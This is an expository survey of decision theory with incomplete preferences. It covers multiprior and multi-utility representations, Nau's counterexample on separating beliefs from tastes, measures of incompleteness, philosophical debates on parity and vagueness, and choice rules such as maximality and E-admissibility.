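Bewley's agent compares two acts under one prior at a time. In *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020) describe an agent who knows only the range of each act's possible expected utilities. This agent prefers f to g if the lowest expected utility of f is higher than the highest of g. The model allows a different set of priors for each side of the comparison, so a doctor, for example, can hold a new treatment to a stricter standard than the existing one.

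An agent with these twofold preferences may fail to prefer an act that is better in every state. The bet plus 0.5 is better than the bet whatever the weather, but their ranges overlap, so the agent doesn't rank them. The agent would prefer the improved bet only if the improvement exceeded 2.1. This failure follows from the model's main axiom, by which two acts that are both unranked against the same constant act are also unranked against each other. Echenique and colleagues prove that a twofold preference can satisfy monotonicity or independence only if it reduces to expected utility with a single prior.

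These features make the model implausible as a standard of rationality, but they may describe people who find it hard to work out what would happen in each state. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do. Bewley's agent can see this without precise beliefs about the other bidders. A twofold agent may overbid, because the range of results from a higher bid overlaps with the range from bidding what the item is worth.

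Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, propose a less demanding comparison. Their hope-and-prepare agent considers f at least as good as g if both the lowest and the highest expected utility of f are at least as high as those of g. If all three agents have the same utility function and the same single set of priors, the twofold agent ranks the fewest pairs and the hope-and-prepare agent the most:

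| Comparison | Twofold | Bewley | Hope-and-prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet and no bet | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| Bet plus 0.5 and bet | Unranked | Prefers bet plus 0.5 | Prefers bet plus 0.5 |
| Bet and opposite bet | Unranked | Unranked | Prefers bet |

The extra ranking in the last row violates independence. The hope-and-prepare agent prefers the bet to its opposite. If we mix each of these equally with the bet, the first mixture is the bet again, and the second amounts to not betting because the gains and losses cancel. But the agent doesn't rank these two mixtures.

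### Several sets of priors

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* keeps independence and relaxes transitivity instead. An agent with generalised Bewley preferences has a collection of sets of priors, and considers f at least as good as g if, in at least one set, f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior. We can think of each set as the opinion of one forecaster. With a single forecaster, this is Bewley's model. If each forecaster has only one prior, the agent's preferences are complete but may not be transitive.

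Forecasters who disagree too much can make the agent's preferences incoherent. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.4, and another puts it between 0.45 and 0.6. A sure loss of 0.1 is better than the bet under all of the first forecaster's priors, and the bet is better than a sure gain of 0.1 under all of the second's. The agent therefore considers the loss at least as good as the bet and the bet at least as good as the gain, although it prefers the gain to the loss. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* shows that such reversals are impossible if and only if every two forecasters' sets of priors have a prior in common. If the ranges were 0.3 to 0.45 and 0.4 to 0.6, for example, neither forecaster would rank the bet against not betting, so the agent's preferences would have a gap there.

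Requiring full transitivity gives Bewley's model again. If we require only completeness and the absence of these reversals, an agent facing two states must have a single prior, but with more states it may, for example, decide by majority vote among three priors. With two states, such as rain and no rain, the prior with the middle probability of rain is always in the majority, so the vote gives the same result as using that prior alone. With three or more states there may be no middle prior, and the vote can then produce cycles, as it did with three utility functions.

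## Telling incomplete beliefs from incomplete tastes

Bewley's model assumes that the agent can rank every pair of lotteries, and the theorems about lotteries assume that the agent knows every probability. In many hard choices, neither assumption holds. Somebody choosing between a job at a new company and one at an old company may not know how likely the new one is to fail, and may also be unsure how much job security matters compared with interesting work. Economists say that such a person has incomplete beliefs and incomplete tastes. If an agent can't rank two acts, that alone doesn't show whether beliefs or tastes are responsible, but some comparisons isolate one of them.

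### Comparisons that isolate each source

Suppose an agent can win a week's holiday, a weekend away or nothing. The week has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, but the agent can't decide whether the weekend is worth 0.4 or 0.8. It also can't decide whether the probability of rain is 0.3 or 0.6. It considers one act at least as good as another when the expected utility is at least as high under all four combinations:

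| Act | Rain 0.3, weekend 0.4 | Rain 0.3, weekend 0.8 | Rain 0.6, weekend 0.4 | Rain 0.6, weekend 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend for certain | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Even chance of the week | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Week if it rains | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weekend if it stays dry | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The weekend and the even chance of the week are both constant acts, so the failure to rank them must come from incomplete tastes. By varying the chance of the week, we can find the full range over which the two options are unranked, which is from 0.4 to 0.8.

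To isolate beliefs, we compare the bet on rain with a lottery over the same two prizes, the week and nothing. Both utility functions agree about these prizes, so the gap in preference between the bet and an even chance of the week must come from beliefs. The same gap exists for any chance of winning between 0.3 and 0.6. Some experimental evidence suggests that people's gaps come more from imprecise tastes than from imprecise beliefs.

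The gap between the weekend and the bet on rain involves both incomplete beliefs and incomplete tastes. The bet is better only if rain has probability 0.6 and the weekend is worth 0.4. Now suppose the agent relies on two advisers. One puts the probability of rain at 0.3 and the value of the weekend at 0.4, and the other puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both advisers favour the weekend, so there is no gap. The two tests still give the same ranges as before, because they measure how far beliefs and tastes vary but not which beliefs go with which tastes.

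A probability–utility pair combines a prior with a utility function. Nau (2006) observes in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that analysts often assess probabilities and utilities separately, and that it is then natural to allow every combination. A set of pairs that need not include every combination is more general, and can also describe the agent with two advisers.

Even the test for beliefs depends on the assumption about tastes that winning matters equally in every state. Suppose an agent is sure that the probability of rain is 0.5, but can't decide how much prizes matter when it rains compared with when it stays dry. If the ratio could be anything from 3/7 to 3/2, this agent has the same preferences as one with a fixed utility scale and probabilities of rain from 0.3 to 0.6. Nau points out that preferences alone, complete or incomplete, can't distinguish the two. The usual convention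 is to give the best and worst prizes the same utilities in every state and treat whatever is left as belief.

### Why sets of pairs are hard to work with

The proofs for sets of priors and for sets of utility functions both rely on convexity. If two utility functions respect an agent's preferences, so does their average. Pairs of a probability and a utility function don't have this property. For the agent with two advisers, averaging the probabilities and utilities separately gives a probability of 0.45 and a utility of 0.6. The advisers value the weekend if it stays dry at 0.28 and 0.32, so the agent prefers a 32.5 per cent chance of the week to the weekend if dry. The averaged pair reverses that preference because it values the weekend if dry at 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33.

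We can instead average the two advisers' expected utilities for each act. This average respects every ranking on which the advisers agree, but it isn't a pair, because the weekend's utility is about 0.67 if it rains and 0.55 if it stays dry. A function is called state-dependent when the utility of a prize varies with the state in this way. For this agent, only the advisers' two pairs respect all the preferences, and every function between them is state-dependent.

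Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane met this difficulty in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (1995), which gives axioms for representing preferences by sets of pairs and allows a countable list of prizes. Separating hyperplanes are hard to use here because the set of pairs is usually not convex and may even be disconnected. They instead used transfinite induction, a method of proof that works through an infinite, ordered series of steps.

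An example from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, which Nau discusses, shows that a preference can satisfy all their axioms even though no probability–utility pair agrees with it. There are two states and three prizes. One pair gives the first state a probability of 0.1 and the middle prize a utility of 0.1, and the other pair gives them 0.3 and 0.4. The agent strictly prefers one act to another when both pairs favour it. Then add two strict preferences: the middle prize is better than a 10 per cent chance of the best prize, and worse than a 40 per cent chance. Each original pair makes one of these a tie, so neither agrees with the enlarged preference. All the functions between the two pairs do agree with it, but they are state-dependent, so they are not probability–utility pairs. Some of them come as close as we like to being pairs, and Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane therefore also gave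 axioms for these "almost state-independent" utilities.

The example depends on strict preferences that need not hold by any fixed margin. Nau uses weak preference and a closed-graph axiom, so to rank the middle prize above a 10 per cent chance, the agent must rank it at least as high as a slightly larger chance, such as 10.1 per cent. The axioms then force further rankings until only the pair with 0.3 and 0.4 remains. Imposing a margin at both ends contradicts the axioms.

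### Nau's counterexample

Under Anscombe and Aumann's axioms, complete preferences can be represented by a single pair of a probability and a utility. Nau shows that without completeness, the remaining axioms don't guarantee a representation by a set of such pairs, even with finitely many states and prizes.

Without completeness, the axioms other than state-independence give a closed convex set of state-dependent functions. The remaining axiom is meant to separate beliefs from tastes:

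- **State-independence.** Take two lotteries p and q, and an event E whose lowest probability is above zero. If the agent finds getting p in E at least as good as getting q in E, the same is true for every other event. In each comparison, the acts agree outside the event.

The axiom implies only that at least one function in the representing set is a pair. If preferences are complete, the set contains a single function, so that function must be a pair. The axiom extends rankings from one event to others, so it has little effect when the agent has few rankings to extend.

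Nau's counterexample has three states. With the holiday prizes, the act X gives nothing in state 1, the weekend in state 2 and the week in state 3. The agent makes four judgements:

1. Each state has a probability of at least 0.1.
2. X is at least as good as an even chance of the week.
3. The advantage of X over the even chance is enough to make up for getting the weekend instead of a 90 per cent chance of the week in state 1.
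4. That advantage is also enough to make up for getting a 10 per cent chance of the week instead of the weekend in state 2.

Let d be the expected utility of X minus 0.5, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of states 1 and 2. If the weekend has the same utility u in every state, the last two judgements require

d ≥ p₁(0.9 − u) and d ≥ p₂(u − 0.1).

For any u, at least one right-hand side is positive, so every pair that fits the judgements makes X worth more than 0.5. X's lowest possible value is about 0.564, when the three states have probabilities of 0.41, 0.10 and 0.49 and u is about 0.743.

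A state-dependent function can avoid this conclusion by valuing the weekend at 0.9 in state 1 and at 0.1 in state 2, which makes both right-hand sides zero. With the same three probabilities, X is then worth 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.49 = 0.5. The state-independence axiom doesn't exclude this function, because the four judgements imply hardly any rankings between two lotteries in a single event, and every agent would accept the ones they do imply, such as preferring a higher chance of the best prize. The agent can therefore leave X and a 55 per cent chance of the week unranked, although every pair compatible with its judgements favours X.

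### A stronger axiom

Nau's remedy is to extend trade-offs as well as direct rankings:

- **Strong state-independence.** Suppose that f ≿ g, and that this advantage is enough to make up for getting p instead of q in event E. Then it is also enough to make up for getting p instead of q in any other event F, once we multiply the size of that exchange by the lowest probability of E divided by the highest probability of F.

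The multiplier makes the condition safe for every pair, because even if E is as unlikely and F as likely as the agent's beliefs allow, the exchange in F can't outweigh the one in E.

In the counterexample, the lowest probability of state 1 is 0.1 and the highest probability of state 2 is about 0.444. The advantage of X is large enough to offset the exchange in state 1, so it must also offset 0.1/0.444, or 22.5 per cent, of that exchange in state 2. Under the troublesome function, this partial exchange lowers the value by 0.225 × 0.10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.018, but X has no advantage to offset it, so the axiom excludes the function. Applying the axiom once in each available way raises the lowest value of X from 0.5 to 0.54, and repeating this brings it towards 0.564.

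Nau proves that the stronger axiom, together with the others, holds exactly when the representing set is the convex hull of a set of pairs. The set may still contain state-dependent functions, but each is an average of pairs, so we can discard them without changing any ranking. If finitely many judgements generate the preference, we can find the set directly by listing the linear inequalities that the judgements impose, keeping the pairs that satisfy them all, and adding the averages of those pairs.

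Seidenfeld suggested another way to fill in the missing rankings. The original axioms don't allow the agent to consider a 55 per cent chance of the week at least as good as X, because adding that ranking would lead to a contradiction. On this suggestion, the agent must therefore prefer X. This follows if preferences are complete, since ruling out one ranking leaves only the opposite one, but an agent with incomplete preferences may leave the two options unranked. Nau thinks the principle may be useful but is then a further axiom that needs its own defence, which seems right for anyone who accepts incomplete preferences.

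### Agents with only one kind of gap

The problem of pairing beliefs with tastes disappears if only one of them is incomplete. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, give axioms for the counterpart of Bewley's model, in which the agent has one prior π and a set U of utility functions:

f ≿ g exactly when E_π[u(f)] ≥ E_π[u(g)] for every u in U.

This agent is indifferent between any act and the lottery that mixes the act's outcomes in proportion to π. The agent therefore treats uncertainty about the weather like a lottery with known chances, and all the gaps in its preferences come from its tastes.

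Ok and colleagues also show that, given independence and continuity, preferences satisfy a partial completeness property exactly when they fit either this model or Bewley's. In both models, for every act, some mixture of the act's own lotteries is at least as good as the act itself. With a single prior, we can weight each lottery by its probability. With a single utility function, we can take the best lottery, which exists because the agent ranks them all.

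An agent with both incomplete beliefs and incomplete tastes can lack such a mixture, as the agent with two advisers does. Take the act that gives the weekend if it rains and an even chance of the week if it stays dry. One adviser puts the probability of rain at 0.6 and the value of the weekend at 0.8, so the mixture has to give the weekend at least 60 per cent of the time to be as good as the act. The other puts them at 0.3 and 0.4, which makes the weekend worse than an even chance of the week, so the mixture can give the weekend at most 30 per cent of the time. No mixture meets both conditions.

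### Agents with both kinds of gap

*Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) gives two sets of axioms for agents with incomplete beliefs and incomplete tastes. It starts from strict preference, so one act is better than another exactly when it has higher expected utility under every pair of a prior and a utility function in a given set. In one form of the representation, this set contains every combination of a prior from one set and a utility function from another. If there is only one utility function, this form is a strict version of Bewley's model, and if there is only one prior, the agent has complete beliefs.

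A similar representation holds for weak preferences if there are finitely many prizes, including a best and a worst, and the preference is a continuous preorder that satisfies independence. A simple case of Nau's axiom is then enough. Suppose that f ≿ g and that

λp + (1 − λ)f ≿ λq + (1 − λ)g.

The ranking must still hold if p replaces q only in some event, and both sides have the same lottery in place of p and q outside that event. In other words, an advantage that makes up for a loss in every state also makes up for the same loss in only some states.

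The proof looks at the corners of the convex set of state-dependent functions, meaning the functions that aren't averages of others in the set. It shows that each corner is a pair:

1. Suppose that a corner v is not a pair. Then there are lotteries p and q such that v puts p above q overall but below q in some state s.
2. Choose acts f and g that tie under v, while every other function in the set favours f. Not every corner has such acts, but in a finite number of dimensions there is always a corner as close as we like that does, and we can use it instead.
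3. Mix a small chance of p into f and the same chance of q into g. The mixture with f is now better under v, because p beats q. It is also better under the other functions if the chance is small enough.
4. The axiom requires this ranking to hold if p replaces q only in state s. But v puts p below q in that state and ranks f and g equally, so it reverses the ranking. This contradicts the assumption that v belongs to the set.

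The proof uses the assumption of finitely many prizes in its second step. This assumption excludes even ordinary choices about money, where the prizes form a continuous range. The case of an agent with a single prior and several utility functions is easier, and its theorem covers any compact metric space of prizes.

Another approach describes acts without lotteries. In Leonard Savage's 1954 framework, an act assigns an outcome directly to each state, and the agent doesn't know any probabilities in advance. Nau expected results for incomplete preferences to be harder to obtain there, because the methods of convex analysis depend on mixing acts with known chances. Borie (2023), in *Expected Utility in Savage's Framework without the Completeness Axiom*, represents incomplete preferences in Savage's framework by several priors and several utility functions, and allows more freedom in the choice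 of outcomes than earlier theorems did. The same approach covers agents whose preferences are incomplete only because of their beliefs or only because of their tastes.

### Measuring how incomplete preferences are

The two tests also provide measures. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, define three of them for prizes of money:

- **Belief incompleteness** is the width of the range of chances at which the agent can't choose between a bet on an event and a lottery with the same two prizes.
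- **Taste incompleteness** is the width of the range of sure amounts that the agent can't rank against a given lottery.
- **Overall incompleteness** is the width of the range of sure amounts that the agent can't rank against a given bet.

Suppose an agent puts the probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.6, and can't decide whether the utility of money is the amount itself or its square root. A bet pays $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The agent's belief incompleteness is 0.3, the width of the probability range. Karni and Vierø prove that this figure doesn't depend on the stakes or the utility functions, provided the agent allows every combination of probability and utility function.

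The bet's value ranges from $9, with the lower probability and the square root as utility, to $60, with the higher probability and the amount itself as utility, so the range is $51 wide. We can't split this $51 uniquely into a part due to beliefs and a part due to tastes. The difference in probability, multiplied by the stakes, accounts for $30. But taste incompleteness is $21 for a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of winning and $24 for one with a 60 per cent chance, and the agent can't say which of these lotteries the bet resembles.

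Small stakes separate beliefs from tastes much more cleanly. If the bet pays $100 when it rains and $99 otherwise, the overall range is only slightly wider than 30 cents, and almost all of it comes from beliefs. Both utility functions are close to straight lines over a one-dollar difference, so doubts about risk hardly matter.

The same reasoning applies to investment. Suppose the agent holds equal numbers of two securities, one paying $1 if it rains and the other $1 if it stays dry. An agent with inertia keeps its holdings as long as the ratio of the rain security's price to the other's is between 0.3/0.7 and 0.6/0.4, or about 0.43 and 1.5. This range depends only on beliefs, however unsure the agent is about its attitude to risk. If it starts with unequal holdings, tastes matter too. An analyst studying an investor's beliefs should therefore look at trades that start from a riskless position.

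These measures also allow comparisons between agents. Karni and Vierø call one agent's beliefs about an event more incomplete than another's if, whenever the second agent can't rank a lottery against a bet on the event, the first can't either. The definition for tastes is similar. These definitions don't rank every pair of agents. If one agent's probabilities of rain run from 0.1 to 0.3 and another's from 0.5 to 0.8, neither range contains the other, so neither agent's beliefs count as more incomplete. Comparing the widths of the ranges instead ranks any two agents on a given bet.

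### Quantum acts

The difficulty Nau found reappears when quantum measurements replace lotteries. In *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation*, dated November 2026, an act assigns an effect to each state of the world. An effect mathematically describes one possible result of a measurement on a quantum system. We can think of the agent as receiving a prize if that result occurs. The probability of the result depends on the condition of the system, which physicists describe by a density operator ρ.

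The theorem represents the agent by a set of pairs (p, ρ), where p gives the probabilities of the ordinary states. One act is at least as good as another exactly when every pair in the set gives it at least as high a value of

Σ p(s) Tr(ρ f(s)).

The term Tr(ρ f(s)) is the probability that ρ assigns to the effect f(s), so the sum is the overall probability of winning. The density operator replaces the utility function of the classical theorem, and each pair now combines a belief about the states with a view of the quantum system.

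To obtain this form, the theorem assumes that each function in the set ranks effects in the same way in every state. It isn't enough for the agent's preferences between effects to be the same in every state, because several functions together can produce such preferences even if some of them, taken alone, rank effects differently in different states. This assumption is stronger than Nau's strong state-independence because it concerns the representing functions directly, rather than the agent's preferences. The theorem also assumes that the agent never considers a constant act worse when its effect becomes more probable under every density operator.

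The model reduces to the classical case if every effect has a fixed chance that doesn't depend on the quantum system. The density operator then makes no difference, and the agent has one utility scale and several probability distributions over the states, as in Bewley's model.

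## Incomparability, parity and vagueness

In the representation theorems, there is a gap between two options when neither is at least as good as the other. Philosophers disagree about what relation, if any, holds between such options. Some think that the options can't be compared at all, some that they are related in a fourth way, other than better, worse or equal, and others that one is better or the two are equal, although it is vague or unknown which. Most of this debate is about which option is better rather than which one somebody prefers, but the same definitions apply because participants usually assume that "at least as good as" is a preorder.

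### The small-improvement argument

Versions of the small-improvement argument for preferences go back to the 1950s. As Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, recount, philosophers including Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit applied it to values in the 1980s. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, discuss an example that the philosopher Ruth Chang based on Raz's work, in which somebody compares a career as a clarinettist with one as a lawyer:

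1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The clarinet career with an extra $10 of salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The improved clarinet career is still not better than the legal career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, the improved one would be better than the legal career, because any improvement breaks a tie.
5. So the original careers are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

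The reasoning is valid for any preorder, so critics have to reject one of the first three steps.

One reply is that we don't know how the careers compare. Someone who can't tell which is better isn't entitled to say that neither is. If one career is in fact far better, an extra $10 wouldn't make the comparison any easier. Andersson and Herlitz answer that in many such cases more information wouldn't help, since no expert could tell us whether patriotic duties matter more than duties to a parent. Chang finds it hard to believe that there is always a precise but undiscoverable truth about whether one more dollar would make a career better than a very different one. These answers don't rule out undiscoverable truths. The reply is more demanding for preferences, though, because it requires a fact about what a person prefers that the person can't discover by thinking about it.

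Another reply is that the careers are equal. Nien-hê Hsieh has suggested that values can be "clumpy", meaning that options fall into broad classes whose members are all equally good. An extra $10 doesn't move the clarinet career into a higher class, so the second step is false. This implies that the same job with higher pay is sometimes no better. The classes must also have boundaries, and just below a boundary an extra $10 would make a career better than all the careers it used to equal.

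The most popular reply is that the comparison is vague. "The clarinet career is better" is a borderline claim, like "he is bald" said of a man with thinning hair, and it remains borderline when the salary goes up by $10. The first and third steps seem true only because we can't definitely assert the opposite.

### Incomparability and parity

Raz accepted the argument and used sweetening as a test for such options. He called them incommensurable, by which he meant incomparable, so there is no rational ranking of them, even as equals. Raz thought that some relationships depend on incomparability. For example, someone who would consider selling time with a spouse doesn't have the kind of marriage in which such exchanges are unthinkable. But refusing to trade isn't clear evidence of incomparability, since the person may think that time with a spouse is better than any sum of money.

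Chang agrees that neither career is better than the other and that they are not equally good, but she denies that they are incomparable. She holds that they are on a par, and in *The possibility of parity* (2002) she defends parity as a fourth way for options to compare. The difference between two options on a par has a size but favours neither. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, she describes her case for parity as an argument by elimination, which has to rule out ignorance and vagueness as well as incomparability.

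To exclude incomparability she uses the chaining argument. Take a novelist and a poet of whom neither is better and who are not equally good:

1. Make the novelist slightly worse in one respect, and repeat this until the novelist is very bad and clearly worse than the poet. This bad novelist and the poet are comparable.
2. When two things are very different, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable if they were comparable before.
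3. Undo the changes one at a time. No step destroys comparability, so the original novelist and the poet are comparable too.

The second step resembles the premise of the paradox of the heap, that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) argues that if "is comparable with" is vague, Chang's argument is most plausibly another version of this paradox, and if the phrase is precise, the argument either assumes its conclusion or has no force against an opponent. *Parity and Comparability* also objects that any difference can be broken down into small changes in single respects, so the second step already excludes incomparability. Chang replies that she intends the step to hold only in certain cases, such as comparing Mozart with Michelangelo, and asks readers to judge those cases for themselves.

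In the example with five prizes, A scores (4, 1) and B scores (1, 4). If we gradually lower A's first score, the gap persists until the score reaches 1, and then B is better. A tiny change in one respect can therefore turn a gap into a ranking. If gaps are cases of incomparability, Chang's second step is false for these prizes. If they are cases of parity, the step can still hold, because the change only replaces one positive relation with another. The scores are consistent with both interpretations, so Chang's premise needs other support.

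The dispute also affects the definition of incommensurability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some authors call two options incommensurable if no positive value relation holds between them. This agrees with the definition "neither better, worse nor equal" only if better, worse and equal are the only positive relations.

### Broome's collapsing argument

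John Broome has long argued that apparent gaps in value are cases of vagueness. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, he discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. A vague word could have many precise meanings, called sharpenings, and a sentence containing the word is definitely true if it is true under all of them. On Broome's view, every sharpening of "better" either ranks one of the student's options above the other or makes them equal, but the result differs between sharpenings.

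Broome's original argument relied on a collapsing principle: if it is definitely false that y is better than x, but not definitely false that x is better than y, then x is definitely better than y. Suppose that for some journeys to Britain, leaving is definitely neither better than staying, nor worse, nor equally good. If the journey gradually becomes safer, there will be a range of journeys for which it is borderline whether leaving is better, because "better" is vague. Throughout this range staying is definitely not better, so the principle implies that leaving is definitely better, which contradicts the assumption that these cases are borderline. Since "better" surely is vague, Broome concluded that there are no such definite gaps.

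The principle has clear counterexamples. Luke Elson prefers large countries for holidays, but otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. It is definitely false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. By the principle, France is definitely better than Ireland, so France must be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome's conclusion but reject the principle because of a similar case about the weight of a statue while a bronze crown is being soldered onto it.

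Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions but thinks it may hold in common cases. Others have proposed a weaker principle, by which x is definitely either better than y or equally good. Elson's example does not refute this weaker principle, which still rules out definite gaps, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends Broome's conclusion without any collapsing principle, by arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases.

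Chang objects that we can settle a vague question by stipulation but can't settle a hard choice that way. Deciding to call a borderline man bald leaves no further question, but deciding to call investment banking a better career than interior design leaves open how the two careers compare. Some defenders of the vagueness view attribute this to the high stakes, or to our knowing that other people would stipulate differently. Chang replies that the question also stays open in trivial cases, such as when a teacher judges which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Defenders can still say that "better" has a kind of vagueness that stipulation can't remove, because its meaning is tied to what we ought to do. Chang thinks they would then need to explain what this new kind of vagueness is.

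### Rabinowicz's model and sets of utilities

Wlodek Rabinowicz starts from the idea that one thing is better than another if people ought to prefer it. Let K be the set of all permissible preference orderings. They may differ because people can reasonably give different weights to the same considerations. For any two options there are four possible attitudes, including a gap. At least one must be permissible, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations. The main ones are:

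| Permissible attitudes to x and y | Relation |
|---|---|
| Only preferring x | x is better |
| Only indifference | Equally good |
| Preferring x and preferring y, with or without the others | On a par |
| Only a gap | Incomparable |

This is close to unanimity over a set of utility functions. Suppose each ordering in K has a utility function that represents it. Then x is better than y exactly when every function ranks x strictly higher, as in Evren's representation. x and y are on a par exactly when some functions rank x higher and others rank y higher, which is how Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem represents a gap in preferences.

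Rabinowicz's model doesn't exactly match Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem. If some functions favour x over y and the rest are indifferent, x is strictly better under the theorem but not in the model. Dorr and colleagues object to this feature of the model, because it allows x to be at least as good as y, and y not to be at least as good as x, without x being better. Adding the average of u₁ and u₂ to the set leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but in Rabinowicz's model it makes indifference between A and B permissible. A preorder therefore doesn't determine which attitudes are permissible.

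It also does not distinguish parity from incomparability. Suppose K contains two orderings of the five prizes, one given by u₁ and the other by u₂. Then A⁺ is better than A, B⁺ is better than B, and the other eight pairs are on a par. If K instead contains a single ordering that ranks only those first two pairs, the other eight are incomparable. If we instead treat u₁ and u₂ as sharpenings of "better", the same two rankings are definite and no others are. The theorems apply in all three cases.

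The views can also be combined. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) shows how to add vagueness to the model without removing the other relations.

### The case for full comparability

Dorr and colleagues defend completeness as part of the logic of comparative words. On their view, if two things are each healthy to some degree, then one is at least as healthy as the other, and the same holds for "good" and "funny". They take apparent exceptions to be borderline cases.

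Part of their evidence is that people readily infer "Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's". If neither paper were at least as good as the other, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. An opponent could say that such sentences presuppose that the papers are comparable. But a presupposition normally survives in an "if" clause. "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down" still suggests that Ryan has a Ferrari, but "even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" sounds fine when nobody knows whether the papers are comparable.

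Another argument uses a principle called Strong Monotonicity: if x is good and y is not, x is better than y. Suppose that a clarinet career is good only with the extra $10, and that some legal career is in a gap with both versions. If the legal career is good, it is better than the clarinet career without the $10. If it isn't good, the clarinet career with the $10 is better. Either way, the legal career can't be in a gap with both versions. But the small-improvement argument seems to work equally well at every salary, so there is nowhere to draw the line between careers that are good and careers that aren't.

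Believers in gaps can reject the principle. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, respond to the arguments based on it. The principle fails, for example, if "good" means at least as good as some standard. If C is the standard for the five prizes, C is good and A is not, yet C isn't better than A. But those who reject the principle this way must accept sentences such as "Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, but Kara isn't healthier than Sam", which sound contradictory.

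The representation theorems hold even if Dorr and colleagues are right about English. Dorr and colleagues don't count "at least as interested in every subject as" as a genuine comparative, and they agree that it can leave two people unranked. "At least as high under every utility function" has the same form. Their view instead counts against the claim that people mean this relation by "better" or "wants more". In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl assume comparability and draw further controversial conclusions from it, which they argue are less implausible than they first seem.

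### What this means for choice

Suppose goodness alone determines what a person ought to do. Then choosing one of two options is permissible exactly when the other isn't better. If the options are incomparable or on a par, both choices are definitely permissible. If the comparison is vague, the permissibility of at least one choice is vague too. If we merely don't know how the options compare, one choice may be wrong without our being able to know it.

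The views also differ about whether reasons run out. For Raz, reason leaves both options open and the will chooses between them. Chang holds that comparisons are what make choices rational, so it matters to her that options on a par are comparable. On her view, a person's existing reasons don't decide between such options, but the person can create a new reason by committing to one option, or can drift into an option without committing to it. Broome objects that the student might take all his commitments into account and still face options he can't rank.

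The disagreement is sharpest over a series of choices. Suppose the student turns down a fairly safe journey to Britain in order to stay, and the next day decides to make a more dangerous journey instead. Each choice was between unranked options, but he ends up with a worse journey than the one he turned down. Under every sharpening of "better", either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous one. Broome concludes that one of the two choices was definitely wrong, though there may be no answer as to which. He doesn't infer that the student ought to stay on the second day, since the mistake may lie mostly in the first choice. Chang thinks neither choice need be a mistake, because such choices let people change the direction of their lives, even if they end up somewhat worse off.

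## Which options an agent with gaps may choose

An agent with preference gaps still has to choose something from the menu. If its preferences were complete, it could choose an option that is at least as good as all the others. With gaps, there may be no such option, so the agent needs a weaker rule. Decision theorists disagree about how much weaker the rule should be.

### Optimal, maximal and E-admissible options

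An option on a menu can meet any of three standards:

- **Optimal.** It is at least as good as everything else on the menu.
- **Maximal.** The agent strictly prefers nothing else on the menu to it.
- **E-admissible.** It is best, or tied for best, under at least one utility function or prior in the convex set that represents the agent. The E stands for expectation.

If preferences are complete, all three standards select the same options. They differ on the menu of A (4, 1), B (1, 4) and C (2, 2). Because there is a gap between every two of these prizes, none is optimal and all three are maximal. Only A and B are E-admissible, because no weighting of the two scores puts C first. If u₁ has weight λ and u₂ has weight 1 − λ, A scores 1 + 3λ and B scores 4 − 3λ. These add up to 5, so at least one of them is 2.5 or more, while C always scores 2.

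We can't see this by comparing the prizes in pairs. Suppose we replace C with a prize that scores c on both functions. There is a gap between this prize and each of A and B whenever c is between 1 and 4, but the prize is E-admissible only if c is at least 2.5.

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, applies both rules to sets of priors and notes that every E-admissible option is maximal. That result assumes that the agent strictly prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every prior. The five-prize agent also counts a gain on one score alone as an improvement, so an option that ties for best under u₁ alone may not be maximal. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, avoids this problem by first removing every option that another equals or beats in every state and beats in at least one. After this step,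 maximality and E-admissibility also agree on every menu of two options.

### Menus that include lotteries

C is no longer maximal if the agent can also choose the even chance of A or B, because that lottery is better than C. When the menu contains every lottery over the three prizes, the two rules agree, and both permit A, B and every lottery between A and B.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give general conditions for this agreement in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, extending a theorem by the statistician Peter Walley. The rules agree if there are finitely many states, the set of priors is convex and closed, and the menu is closed and contains every mixture of its options. They also agree if the set of priors is open instead of closed, provided the menu consists of the mixtures of finitely many acts.

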